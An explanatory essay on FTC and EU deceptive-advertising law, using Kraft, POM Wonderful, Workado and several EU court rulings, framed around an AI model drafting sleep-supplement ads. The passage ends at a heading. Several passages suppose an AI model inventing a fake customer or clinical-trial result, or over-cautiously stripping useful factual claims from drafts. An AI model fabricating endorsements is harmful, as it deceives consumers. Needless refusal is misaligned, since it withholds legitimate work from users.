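The FTC does not hold advertisers responsible for every misunderstanding. In its standard example, from a 1963 decision, a few people may believe that all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark, but a baker in the United States may still use the name. A reading counts only if it is reasonable, though it doesn't have to be the only reasonable reading or the one most people would choose. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if it is secondary and the main message is accurate.

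Under this rule, anyone who writes copy has to look for false interpretations of a sentence, even if it also has an innocent one, and ask whether a fair number of ordinary readers would arrive at them. EU law uses a different standard, the average consumer.

When an advertiser aims at a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would respond. Terminally ill people might be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure, whereas doctors read about a prescription drug with professional knowledge. In a weight-loss case, the commissioners reasoned that a promise of weight loss without dieting is unusually attractive because many people who want to lose weight regard dieting as "bitter medicine". The sleep supplement's readers are presumably in a similar position. The same sentence could therefore pass in a pharmacists' trade magazine and fail in an advertisement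 shown to insomniacs, so an assistant needs to know, or at least guess, who will read the text.

The seller's intentions matter much less. Matthew Tupper, a former president of the juice company POM Wonderful, argued that the FTC had not proved he knew the company's advertisements were misleading. The appeals court rejected this argument. Srinivasan (2015), in *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*, explains that liability is strict when the FTC seeks only an order against future violations, and that the FTC has had to show an individual's knowledge only when it sought money. Under US law, unlike under Anthropic's definition, a seller can be responsible for a deceptive advertisement that they sincerely believe is fair.

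Evidence of a seller's intent helps the FTC prove its case. If the seller meant an advertisement to convey a certain message, the FTC presumes that it is reasonable for consumers to read the advertisement that way. A seller's request that an AI assistant "make it sound as if doctors recommend it" would therefore be evidence against the seller.

### Puffery and opinion

The FTC generally does not bring cases over puffery, which is obvious exaggeration or vague praise that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. The same is generally true of subjective claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell. For example, "the coziest capsule on the shelf" contains no factual claim about how well the capsule works.

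The same word can be puffery in one advertisement and part of a factual claim in another, so a list of permitted boasts would miss some deceptive uses. The company Jay Norris advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" and argued that nobody takes such language literally. The FTC accepted that people use "miracle" loosely. But it concluded that, alongside the advertisement's grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna, the phrase would make readers more inclined to believe that the antenna outperformed other types.

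An honest opinion is usually safe if consumers understand its source and how much weight to give it. But a statement labeled as opinion can still be deceptive if the speaker doesn't believe it, if the advertisement misstates the speaker's qualifications, or if readers would reasonably take it as fact. For this reason, the FTC generally treats an expert's opinion as a factual claim. A sleep specialist's "I recommend these capsules" is more likely to count as a factual claim than a customer's "I love these capsules." An assistant that invents either speaker creates a further problem.

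### Kraft and the calcium in the cheese

In the early 1980s Kraft was losing customers to cheaper imitation cheese slices. It responded with a campaign telling parents that each Kraft Single was made from five ounces of milk. This was true, but processing destroyed about 30% of the calcium in that milk, and most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Kraft's.

In one television commercial, which began running in 1985, a mother admitted that she had thought of skimping on her daughter. She said that imitation slices "use hardly any milk" but "Kraft has five ounces per slice", so the girl's bones would get the calcium they needed. The commercial showed milk filling a glass to a five-ounce mark.

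The FTC found two implied claims in this commercial. The first was that a slice has as much calcium as five ounces of milk. The commissioners based this on the word "has", the repetition of the exact quantity, the word "so" linking milk to calcium, and the image of the glass. The second was that a slice has more calcium than most imitation slices. They based this on the comparison in the words "hardly any" and "but", and on a picture of a nearly empty glass that appeared as the mother mentioned imitation slices.

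Kraft had tried to fix the wording while the campaign was running. In January 1986 it changed "has five ounces" to "is made from five ounces". In March 1987 it added a small caption to the commercials and a footnote to the print ads, disclosing that a slice has 70% of the calcium of five ounces of milk. The disclosure was accurate and addressed the right point, but the administrative law judge who first heard the case found that the new wording and the disclosure were confusing and inconspicuous, and did not dispel the original impression.

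A second commercial, set at a school photo session, used the corrected phrase "made from" and did not mention imitation slices. The judge still found both claims in it. The commissioners found only the first, because nothing in the words or pictures suggested a comparison with other brands.

The commissioners relied on their own interpretation of the campaign to decide how viewers understood it, then checked that interpretation against the available consumer research. In a survey Kraft commissioned after the advertisements ran, only an insignificant percentage of respondents detected the disputed claims. The commissioners considered some of the research methods unsound and decided that the evidence did not refute their findings.

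Kraft told the appeals court that no reasonable person could think a slice weighing three-quarters of an ounce contains five ounces of milk. Flaum answered that the issue was whether people might think it contains the calcium in five ounces of milk, since few shoppers know that processing removes some of the calcium. The court also rejected Kraft's argument that the difference was immaterial to buyers, and it upheld the FTC's order in July 1992. Kraft remained free to advertise milk and calcium, and Flaum suggested it could say that each slice has the calcium equivalent of 3.5 ounces of milk. Refusing to write about calcium at all would have been the wrong remedy, because giving the accurate amount was enough to fix the problem.

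### POM Wonderful and the promising studies

POM Wonderful sells pomegranate juice and pomegranate supplements. Between 2003 and 2010 it promoted them with medical research it had paid for, often in a playful style. One advertisement showed a bottle of juice as an intravenous drip under the headline "Life support". Others were more sober, such as one for its pills in the July 2010 issue of *Playboy* that cited $34 million of medical research. It described a "preliminary" study on erections, an "initial" study with "hopeful results" for prostate health, and a third with "promising results" for the heart.

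The legal argument depended on the difference between an efficacy claim, that a product works, and an establishment claim, that science has shown it works. To make an establishment claim, an advertiser must have evidence that would satisfy the relevant scientists. The FTC's lawyers challenged 43 advertisements and other promotional items. The administrative law judge found implied claims about treating or preventing disease in 19 of them, and claims of clinical proof in 14 of those. *Opinion of the Commission* (Ohlhausen, 2013) reports that on appeal the commissioners found more of the items deceptive, with 36 making efficacy claims and 34 of those also making establishment claims.

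POM's main defense was that its advertisements used cautious words. The commissioners replied that one or two adjectives do not change the net impression when the rest of the text describes the results in wholly positive terms, and that "promising" is itself praise. The medical symbols, the references to journals and the millions spent on research reinforced the positive impression. Words such as "may" and "can" did not help POM, according to FDA Law Blog's *FTC Hammers POM Wonderful* (2013). Tushnet's *The FTC, with one partial concurrence and one full* (2013) summarizes why the jokes did not help either: humor might attract consumers to an advertisement, but they would stay for its serious message.

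POM's selective reporting made the impression more misleading. The company advertised a 30% decrease in arterial plaque based on a study in which ten patients drank the juice. By 2006, two larger studies, with 73 and 289 participants, had found no significant difference between the juice and a placebo in artery wall thickness, the measure the small study had used. POM kept advertising the 30% figure until 2009 without mentioning the larger studies. In its publicity for the study on erections, it reported the answers to one unvalidated question and left out the result on the validated questionnaire, which showed no meaningful benefit. An assistant working from the seller's summary could not have noticed these gaps unless it asked about other studies.

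The FTC did not hold that every mention of research implies proof. An advertiser can describe a study in enough detail for consumers to judge it. The commissioners also indicated that they might have decided differently if an advertisement had plainly said the evidence was inconclusive.

They found the implied claims by reading the advertisements, without needing a consumer survey. One survey in the record was POM's own, from May 2009. According to the FTC's *Complaint Counsel's Opposition to Respondents' Motion to Strike the Bovitz Survey* (2011), POM wanted it removed because the survey had tested billboards, and the FTC was not challenging any billboards. POM's objection was reasonable in principle, because a survey measures reactions to the text people saw, and a billboard has far fewer words than a magazine page.

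In January 2015 the appeals court in Washington upheld the finding of deception. Judge Srinivasan wrote that the court would have found the original 19 items deceptive even without deferring to the FTC. The court narrowed only the part of the order that set how many clinical trials POM would need in future.

### Copy tests and the significant minority

The most direct way to learn what an advertisement conveys is to show it to people and ask them, which researchers call a copy test. The FTC also accepts expert opinion, consumer testimony and other reliable evidence, but Andrews and Maronick (1995) report that copy tests had become the main form of outside evidence in these cases. The FTC doesn't require outside evidence, but often gives it substantial weight when a claim is hard to identify by reading alone.

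Survey results depend on how the questions are worded. *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising* (Preston and Richards, 1986) describes a test of a sweater labeled "Cashmora", which contained no cashmere. When researchers asked people what they thought of the sweater, 12% volunteered that it contained cashmere. When they asked what it was made of, 22% did. A survey can miss a belief people hold if its questions are too vague, or suggest one they hadn't formed if its questions are too pointed.

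A control group helps to separate the effect of the advertisement from guesses and prior beliefs. Suppose that 40% of people who see the supplement advertisement with the clinical-trial line say that trials have shown that the capsules work. Some people would say that about any supplement. The researchers therefore show a second group the same advertisement without the line, and 25% of them say it too. The effect of the line is the difference:

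40% − 25% = 15 percentage points

The FTC and the courts then have to decide whether 15% is enough. The FTC considers a material practice deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". The Deception Statement doesn't define this as a percentage, and the older cases that Preston and Richards collected give only a rough idea of the threshold. In 1952 the FTC ruled that 9% was sufficient in a case about an arthritis remedy. In 1972 the tire maker Firestone produced a survey in which 85% of people did not see the alleged safety claims in its advertising. An appeals court rejected this defense because misleading the other 15%, or even 10%, would be bad enough. The FTC rejected another allegation against Firestone, which was supported by the answers of only 1.4% of respondents. In later cases the percentages were typically higher, and in one against Sun Oil they exceeded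 60%.

The advertising industry objected that figures like Firestone's might reflect ordinary confusion. Its trade association funded a study by Jacob Jacoby and colleagues, who showed short television clips to 2,700 people in shopping malls. Each person watched two clips and judged whether six statements about each were true or false. Viewers got about 30% of the answers wrong, and they misunderstood speeches and entertainment programs as well as commercials. The argument was that if 30% is the natural error rate, an advertisement that misleads 15% of its audience is clearer than average.

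Jacoby was right that some misunderstanding is unavoidable, but an average over dozens of unrelated clips is a poor baseline. It includes lucky and unlucky guesses on a true-or-false quiz, and it doesn't measure how many people would believe a tire is safe in all conditions if the advertisement had not suggested it. A control group measures that directly. Subtracting a flat 30% from every result would excuse many advertisements that create false beliefs.

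### Can advertisers predict the result?

Kraft mainly argued on appeal that the FTC should not be allowed to find implied claims without consumer evidence, because what people infer from an advertisement depends on their education, their experience and where they see it. Kraft doubted that five commissioners, most of whom had little background in advertising, could reproduce those inferences. The commissioners also read the complaint first, so they knew which implied claims to look for. When companies sue for false advertising under a different statute, the Lanham Act, judges generally do require evidence of how consumers understood an implied claim.

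Kraft added that the uncertainty discourages honest advertising, because a company can test its copy, find that consumers see nothing false in it, and still lose its case. The safest response is to drop factual comparisons, which help shoppers most, and run advertisements that convey little beyond a pleasant mood. An assistant that applied the test too cautiously could likewise remove useful factual claims from its users' drafts.

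Flaum replied that implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible. The FTC may rely on its own analysis only when a claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement", and it may not go on a "fishing expedition" for barely discernible ones. He also credited the FTC with more experience of deceptive advertising than most courts have. The Supreme Court had ruled similarly in a 1985 case about a lawyer who promised clients that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, without explaining that they would still owe costs. It held that a state does not need a survey to prove deception that obvious.

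This settles the law but does not fully answer the objection, because the commissioners themselves decide in the first instance whether a claim is clear enough to need no survey. Judge Manion agreed with the result in *Kraft* but raised this concern in a separate opinion, and urged the FTC to develop a survey method that advertisers could use in advance. Flaum conceded that there was a compelling policy case for making outside evidence the norm. Stolle (1995), in *The FTC's Reliance on Extrinsic Evidence in Cases of Deceptive Advertising*, proposed that the agency address the matter through an interpretive rule. Twenty years later, POM Wonderful asked the Supreme Court to make judges decide, without deferring to the FTC, whether a truthful advertisement misleads a minority of consumers, but the Court declined to hear the case.

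In the POM litigation, experienced readers agreed on the plainest cases but disagreed on a large share of the rest, which gives some idea of how unpredictable the test is. The administrative law judge and the commissioners read the same 43 items against the same record. They agreed that 19 were deceptive, and the appeals court said it would have reached the same conclusion on its own reading. They disagreed about 17 others, and Ohlhausen, who wrote the commissioners' opinion, would also have found fewer items deceptive than the majority did.

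## Materiality and evidence: which false impressions count

The third element of deception under US law is materiality, which means that the false impression must be likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product. Suppose the supplement advertisement shows an actor pretending to be asleep in bed. A few viewers may believe she is really sleeping, but nobody will buy the capsules for that reason, so the law ignores the false impression.

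A false claim can be material even if it doesn't affect a purchase. The FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which matter to people who already own the car. The FTC also doesn't ask whether consumers have good reasons for their preferences. If insomniacs prefer valerian grown in the mountains, a false claim about where it was grown is material even if the lowland kind works equally well. A real difference between two products, however, is immaterial if it is unlikely to affect anyone's choice.

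In the Deception Statement, the FTC calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept". Consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception, and a claim is material if it is likely to change their choice. A finding of materiality is therefore also a finding that injury is likely. Because the injury doesn't have to be financial, someone who pays a fair price for a capsule that works is still injured if they would have turned it down had they known the truth.

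This definition may have been a political compromise. Katherine Armstrong of the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertising, recounts in *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s* that James Miller wanted Congress to require evidence of consumer injury in deception cases. But the statement he signed as FTC chairman requires the agency to show only that the falsehood was likely to matter.

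### What the FTC presumes

The FTC often doesn't need separate proof of materiality. The FTC presumes that the following are material:

- express claims
- implied claims that the seller intended to make
- claims that the seller knew, or should have known, were false
- omitted facts that the seller knew, or should have known, an ordinary consumer would need to evaluate the product
- claims and omissions that significantly involve health, safety or other matters of concern to a reasonable consumer
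- in many cases, information about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, effectiveness or cost

Most of these presumptions rest on the idea that sellers choose words they expect to increase sales. For instance, the maker of Anacin worked hard to distinguish its painkiller from aspirin. The FTC inferred that buyers would care what Anacin really contained, since otherwise the company would have had little reason to make the distinction.

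Where no presumption applies, the FTC may require evidence that consumers would consider the claim important. This evidence can be a reliable survey, credible testimony, or the fact that a product with the advertised feature costs more than a comparable product without it.

Sellers can rebut a presumption by showing that it doesn't apply, for example because the claim had nothing to do with health, or by producing direct evidence that consumers don't care. In its POM Wonderful decision, the FTC repeated its earlier view that this is "not a high hurdle".

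### An invented customer and an invented trial

Suppose the supplement seller asks an assistant to add two claims to the advertisement, one about a trial that never took place and one about a customer who does not exist. The first reads, "In a clinical trial, eight in ten users fell asleep faster." The second reads, "Dana, a nurse, used to lie awake until three. Now she's asleep by eleven."

The trial result is plainly material. It is an express claim about whether a health product works, so several presumptions of materiality apply, and the seller could hardly rebut them by arguing that the result doesn't matter to people with insomnia.

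Dana's story also suggests that the capsules work, although it seems more innocent and a copywriter might regard it as decorative detail. Readers may trust it more than the seller's word because they think she is a real customer with nothing to gain.

The Supreme Court considered a similar trick in 1965. A television commercial for a Colgate-Palmolive shaving product appeared to show a razor shaving sandpaper, but the material was actually plexiglass. The American Bar Association's *Deceptive and Unfair Practices* quotes the Court's rule that misrepresenting "any fact" is deceptive if it materially induces someone to buy. The rule covers misrepresenting the proof offered for a product as well as the product itself.

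Some invented anecdotes are harmless. If Dana were a cartoon sheep, nobody would mistake her for a real customer. A false story about the founder's cat napping on the boxes probably wouldn't sell any capsules. A false story that the founder developed the capsules for her dying father is harder to judge. It makes no claim about what they do, but it could easily move people to buy them, and the FTC cites a legal commentary that counts "more-or-less sentimental considerations" among the things people regard as important. An assistant therefore needs to check stories as well as statistics.

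### Evidence before the claim

Advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, a requirement known as substantiation. Even if the capsules work and "Fall asleep faster" misleads nobody, the seller may still have violated this requirement.

The rule comes from a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn product. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the FTC decided that Pfizer needed support before claiming, for example, that the product would anesthetize nerves in sunburned skin. An early commentary, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, notes that a claim without a reasonable basis would break the law even if it were true.

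The FTC (1984) explained the reasoning in a policy statement on substantiation. A seller who makes an objective claim implies that there are good grounds for it. If the seller is only guessing, the reader has a false belief about the seller's evidence, even if the guess is right. This belief is material because people would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew it was a guess.

How much evidence a seller needs depends on what the advertisement conveys. A seller who writes "tests prove" or "doctors recommend" must have at least that level of support, so the invented trial result would be unlawful even if the capsules worked. If an advertisement doesn't suggest any particular level of support, the FTC asks whether the seller had a reasonable basis, and considers six points that lawyers call the Pfizer factors:

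- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the benefits of the claim if it is true
- the consequences if it is false
- the cost of developing evidence for it
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

For "Fall asleep faster", several of these factors favor a demanding standard. The claim concerns health, and buyers can't easily test it because sleep varies from night to night and a placebo may seem to help. If the claim is false, some buyers may put off seeing a doctor. The cost of a trial favors a lower standard, especially for a small company. The FTC has no formula for combining the factors, so the seller can't be sure in advance how much evidence will be enough.

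A seller who advertises a claim without adequate support breaks the law, even if evidence obtained later proves the claim true. Later evidence may still affect the FTC's response. The FTC thinks it is often inappropriate to bring a case if the claim has proved true. It may also use later evidence to judge whether the seller's original support was adequate, or to narrow an order.

### Did the calcium matter?

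The Seventh Circuit's *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992) explains why the FTC concluded that Kraft's calcium claims mattered to buyers. The commissioners presumed materiality for the claim that Kraft Singles had more calcium than imitation slices, because company documents showed that Kraft intended to convey that claim. They also noted that the advertisements had increased sales even though Singles cost about 40% more than imitation slices.

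The commissioners relied on evidence rather than a presumption to find that the claim that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk was material. In Kraft's own surveys, 71% of respondents had rated calcium as extremely or very important in their decision to buy Singles. A slice had 60 milligrams less calcium than the milk, and that amount would have made up most of the calcium shortfall in the diets of girls aged 9 to 11.

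Kraft's response to warnings was further evidence, from which the commissioners inferred that Kraft itself believed the claim was increasing sales. Before the advertisements ran, the television network ABC asked Kraft to substantiate the claims, and Kraft's advertising agency advised it to do so. A consumer group later warned that the advertisements might be deceptive. A senior executive still recommended keeping the copy unchanged, because the Singles business was growing for the first time in four years and the copy was largely responsible.

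Kraft replied that this evidence showed only that people cared about calcium, not that they cared whether a slice had 70% or 100% of the calcium in the milk. In one of its surveys, just 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying Singles if they learned about the loss. Kraft was right that the claim itself has to matter, not just its subject. But asking people whether they would stop buying a product can miss shoppers who would have chosen the cheaper slices in the first place. The court upheld the FTC's finding, noting that expert witnesses agreed consumers would prefer the slice with all the calcium.

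### What POM needed to prove

POM Wonderful's claims were about disease, so the FTC could presume they were material. POM tried to rebut the presumption with a survey, and the FTC then considered all the evidence. The survey asked people in general terms why they bought the juice, without testing whether the disputed claims would influence them. About 35% of buyers said they chose it because it was "healthy", but the survey didn't ask what they meant.

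POM's own documents were more revealing. According to one, its juice cost roughly 30% more than competing pomegranate juices. According to another, customers "put up with the price" because of the health benefits. Co-owner Lynda Resnick described the juice as "health in a bottle" and called this its unique selling proposition. POM did not dispute materiality in the appeals court.

POM Wonderful disputed how much evidence it needed. The FTC had required randomized, controlled trials for claims to treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer or erectile dysfunction. The D.C. Circuit's *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) describes a prostate study that illustrates why. Researchers gave daily juice to 46 men already treated for prostate cancer and tracked how long a blood marker of tumor growth took to double. The doubling time rose from 15 months to 54. But the study had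 no control group, and the marker's doubling often slows after surgery or radiation whether or not the patient drinks juice.

POM objected that trials were expensive and that researchers could not easily keep participants from knowing they were eating the fruit. The court pointed out that several of POM's own studies had used a placebo drink. A company that can't afford a trial can also make a more modest claim. The court upheld a requirement that POM have at least one randomized trial before making future disease claims, but rejected the FTC's blanket demand for two.

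### Workado and the 98% claim

The same rules apply to companies that sell AI products. Workado sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed it was more than 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), testing showed that it correctly classified AI-generated text outside academic writing only about 53% of the time, which is slightly better than chance.

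The FTC alleged that the model was trained only for academic writing, whereas Workado's customers used it on marketing copy. Even an excellent result on student essays would not have supported the company's claim, because the evidence has to match the advertised use. Materiality was hardly in doubt, since the accuracy figure was an express claim about the product's main function.

Workado settled, so no judge ruled on the allegations. In August 2025, the FTC voted 3–0 to approve an order that bars the company from claiming its detectors are effective unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

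What counts as adequate evidence for an AI product is less clear. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the standards unsettled but expects companies to need information about how they tested and trained the model (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, 2025). There is less dispute that ordinary deception law covers unsupported factual claims, such as that an AI system can replace a lawyer or detect weapons. Sayyed, who criticizes much of the FTC's recent thinking about AI, agrees on this point in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), and groups Workado with the FTC's cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision and Evolv.

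### Are the presumptions too strong?

With presumptions of materiality, the FTC doesn't need a survey to prove that people with insomnia care whether a sleep aid works. Armstrong similarly argues that companies are unlikely to challenge competitors' claims that don't matter to consumers. Critics accept that the presumptions are sometimes appropriate, but argue that the FTC applies them so broadly that a finding of materiality is nearly automatic.

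The main example is Nomi Technologies, which helped shops track customers through signals from their phones. Nomi's privacy policy promised that people could opt out on its website or in the shops, but the shops offered no way to do so. The FTC treated the promise as material and settled with Nomi in 2015. Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented, arguing that people who read the promise were already on the website and could have opted out there, so the false part was unlikely to have changed what they did.

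Manne, Sperry and colleagues concluded in *In the Matter of Nomi Technologies, Inc* (2015) that the FTC had "all-but abandoned" the materiality requirement and made the presumption of materiality effectively impossible to rebut. They argued that the presumption makes sense for advertisements, which companies write to persuade people to buy, but not for every sentence of a privacy policy. They also objected that the FTC was developing the law through settlements, in which it needs only a "reason to believe" that a company broke the law and no court examines its reasoning.

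Sayyed raises a related concern about a policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026. Under it, the FTC would treat AI companies as implying that their systems aim to give users the best possible output, and would presume that this implied claim is material across the whole industry. Yet in the Deception Statement, the FTC promised to take "special caution" over implied claims that no presumption covers. Sayyed thinks the FTC may well be able to prove materiality here, but wants it to do so rather than presume it.

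These criticisms have less force for the text that sellers ask assistants to write. Unlike a privacy policy, an advertisement exists to influence a purchase, so it is reasonable to assume that its factual claims matter. The FTC also had substantial evidence of materiality in both *Kraft* and *POM Wonderful*. An assistant can use the presumptions as a starting point, as long as it allows for exceptions like the cartoon sheep and the founder's cat.

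### What the assistant cannot see

An assistant can usually judge materiality from the draft and some knowledge of the product. Substantiation is much harder to judge, because it depends on evidence that the seller may not have. Two sellers could request the same line, "Helps you fall asleep 15 minutes faster", one with a sound trial to support it and the other with no evidence. Only the first seller's advertisement could be lawful, but the assistant would see no difference between them.

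The assistant's general knowledge can help a little. It may include earlier trials that found no benefit from an ingredient, or the fact that experts would expect a controlled trial for a particular claim. But the assistant can't tell from this whether the seller has commissioned a new trial.

People who write and publish advertisements have long had the same problem. Kraft's advertising agency and ABC didn't have the evidence about calcium, so they told Kraft to provide it. The FTC expects advertising agencies as well as advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims. An assistant can also ask the seller for evidence, though it doesn't need to ask about a statistic or a customer it made up, because it already knows that no evidence exists.

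## The European test for unfair commercial practices

If the supplement seller ships to customers in Italy or Germany, the advertisement must also comply with European Union law. The main statute is the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD. Member states must write its rules into national law, and national authorities and courts enforce them. A national court that is unsure what a rule means can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets the rule and usually leaves the national court to decide the case.

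The UCPD covers anything a business does toward consumers in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product. A court can apply it as a series of questions, starting with the most specific:

1. Is the practice on the list in Annex I?
2. Is it misleading, because of what it tells consumers (Article 6) or what it leaves out (Article 7)?
3. Is it aggressive (Articles 8 and 9)?
4. If not, does it breach the general clause in Article 5?

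A single yes makes the practice unlawful.

### The list of banned practices

Annex I of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive listed 31 banned practices in 2005, and EU legislators have added more since. A court can find a listed practice unfair without asking how consumers would understand it or whether it would change what they buy, but it must ask those questions about any other practice. The list is the same in every member state, and national governments can't add to it.

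Most entries ban falsehoods. A seller may not display a quality mark without permission, claim to be closing down when the business is staying open, or falsely claim that a product cures an illness. An advertisement that promises capsules will cure insomnia when they don't is unlawful even if nobody believes it.

A few entries ban statements that may be true. A seller may not present rights that buyers already have by law as a special feature of the offer. EU law gives most online shoppers 14 days to cancel, so "Only from us: two weeks to change your mind" would generally break this rule. A seller also may not explicitly tell consumers that the seller's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. This ban applies even if the seller really is about to go bankrupt, because the entry doesn't contain the word "falsely". It bans a form of manipulation, since the message works through guilt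 and doesn't need to create a false belief.

### Rewording a banned practice

Annex I is fixed in advance, like a developer's list of forbidden words, but its entries describe what a seller does. Changing the words of a request or an advertisement therefore shouldn't change the result. Fake customer reviews are a good test of this.

The 2005 list already banned sellers from falsely posing as consumers. Amendments that applied from May 2022 added two entries on reviews, summarized by the influencer-marketing company Makeinfluence. A business may not claim that reviews come from people who bought or used the product unless it has taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check. It also may not submit or commission false reviews or endorsements, or misrepresent genuine ones, to promote a product.

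Suppose the supplement seller wants a review from Dana, the nurse who doesn't exist, and tries four requests:

- "Write a fake five-star review."
- "Write a testimonial from a happy customer."
- "Draft some sample feedback for our product page."
- "In 100 words, be a night nurse who finally sleeps."

An assistant that refuses requests based on their wording might refuse only the first of the four. But all four lead to the same banned practice if the seller posts the result as a real customer's opinion. A shop that asks for a fake review to train its staff to spot fakes uses more alarming words than any of them, yet it breaks no rules because it isn't using the review to promote a product.

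A seller therefore can't avoid this entry by rewording the text. But the entry is harder to apply than a list of banned words, because the breach depends on what the seller does with the text, which an assistant can only infer from the request.

Another entry bans sellers from falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to rush consumers into a decision. A seller who writes "Ends at midnight" breaches it if the offer continues the next day. So does one who writes "Tomorrow will be too late" or "We can't hold this price past tonight", though the wording is almost entirely different. A countdown clock that restarts when the page reloads would probably count too, because it shows a false deadline just as clearly without a sentence.

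The seller could switch to "Only three bottles left", which this entry doesn't cover because it applies to time and not stock. The switch changes what the reader believes, not just the wording. If the warehouse is full, the new line is still false information about availability, and a court can deal with it under Article 6.

Annex I thus usually covers a listed tactic even when the wording is new, but it is less reliable against new tactics. A few entries do depend on wording. For example, the entry on the seller's livelihood applies only when the seller raises the subject "explicitly", so a hint about hard times might not be covered. The rest of the UCPD is there partly to cover practices that are not on the list.

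### Misleading actions

Under Article 6, a practice can mislead either because it contains false information or because its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, even if all the information is correct. The average consumer is an imagined member of the audience who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. In both cases, the practice must also be likely to cause this consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken.

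The deception has to concern one of seven groups of subjects, which include the product's main characteristics, its price and the buyer's rights. Together they cover most of what an advertisement could lie about. One subject is the results of tests carried out on the product, which covers the line "No rival has ever beaten it in a clinical trial". Someone choosing between two brands could easily pick the advertised one because of the trials that the line implies.

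This part of Article 6 closely resembles the net impression test in US law. Both tests consider the whole message, so a seller cannot win by proving that each sentence is true. Good faith is no defense in Europe either. Article 11 lets courts and authorities stop an unfair practice, even before it begins, without proof of intent, negligence or actual loss.

The Court of Justice dealt with an honest mistake in *CHS Tour Services* (C-435/11, 2013). Two Austrian agencies sold skiing holidays to British school groups. One of them, Team4 Travel, described certain hotels in its brochure as exclusive, meaning that no other operator could offer them on the same dates. The hotels had agreed to this in their contracts, but they broke the agreement by taking bookings from CHS, the other agency. Team4 Travel didn't know this when it sent out the brochure. CHS sued, and the lower courts sided with Team4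 Travel because it had taken proper care. The Court of Justice ruled that a practice is unfair if it meets the conditions in Article 6, and that a court doesn't need to decide whether the trader also fell short of professional standards of care.

An assistant that in good faith repeats a seller's false description of a trial is in a similar position to whoever wrote that brochure.

### Decisions that count

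The transactional decision requirement serves the same purpose as materiality in US law. Article 2 defines a transactional decision as any decision, including a decision not to act, about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right over it.

In *Trento Sviluppo* (C-281/12, 2013), the Court of Justice read this definition broadly. An Italian supermarket chain's leaflet offered a laptop at a reduced price. A customer went to the store during the promotion, found that the laptop wasn't available, and complained to the AGCM, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law. The AGCM fined the companies. They appealed, and Italy's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice how to read Article 6. The customer had not bought the laptop, but the Court held that a transactional decision also includes decisions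 directly related to a purchase, in particular the decision to enter the shop.

American law similarly treats a deceptive first contact as unlawful even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. Online, clicking on a product page is probably the closest equivalent to entering a shop. A headline that misleads people into clicking could therefore breach Article 6 even if the page they reach is accurate.

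The European requirement looks harder to meet than materiality. The FTC asks whether a claim is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct, whereas a European court has to compare what the consumer would do with and without the deception. The FTC also presumes that express claims and health claims are material, and Article 6 contains no such presumptions. But the broad definition of a decision offsets much of this, because it includes looking at a product, and it's easier to make someone look at a product than buy it. For the practices in Annex I, EU law goes further than any American presumption, since a seller can't avoid liability by proving that consumers didn't care.

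The two systems also treat evidence differently. An American advertiser must have support for a factual claim before making it. Under Article 12 of the UCPD, a court or authority can require a trader to prove that a claim is accurate, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or too weak. The article doesn't specify when the trader must have obtained the proof. A European seller whose guess turned out to be right might therefore win a case that an American seller would lose, although relying on that would be reckless.

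### Misleading omissions

A trader breaches Article 7 by leaving out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or by presenting it unclearly, ambiguously or too late, if this is likely to change the consumer's decision. The same applies to hiding a message's commercial purpose when it isn't obvious from the context. Courts must consider how much space or time the medium allowed and whether the trader provided the information elsewhere.

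The UCPD is more specific once an advertisement becomes an "invitation to purchase", meaning that it describes the product and gives the price in a way that enables consumers to buy. Article 7 then treats certain facts as material unless they are already apparent:

- the product's main characteristics
- the trader's identity and address
- the full price with taxes, and any delivery charges
- any unusual arrangements for payment, delivery or performance
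- any right to cancel

This list doesn't apply to a poster that says "Sleep better tonight", but it probably applies to a website that says "€19.90 a bottle, order here". An assistant can check a draft against most of these items without knowing whether the capsules work, so this is one of the easier parts of the test to automate.

*Canal Digital Danmark* (C-611/14, 2016) concerned a price divided into two parts. The Danish company advertised television subscriptions for 99 or 149 kroner a month. Customers also had to pay 389 kroner every six months for a "card service", which the advertisements showed much less prominently or left out. This added about 65 kroner a month, so the cheaper subscription cost about 164.

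The Court of Justice held that splitting a price and highlighting one part of it is misleading if it gives the average consumer the false impression that the offer is attractive and is likely to affect the decision to subscribe. It left the Danish court to decide whether that had happened. It also ruled that a television commercial's short length can matter when a court considers an omission under Article 7, but can't excuse a misleading presentation under Article 6. The same reasoning would apply to a 20-word advertisement that a seller asks an assistant to write.

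### Aggressive practices

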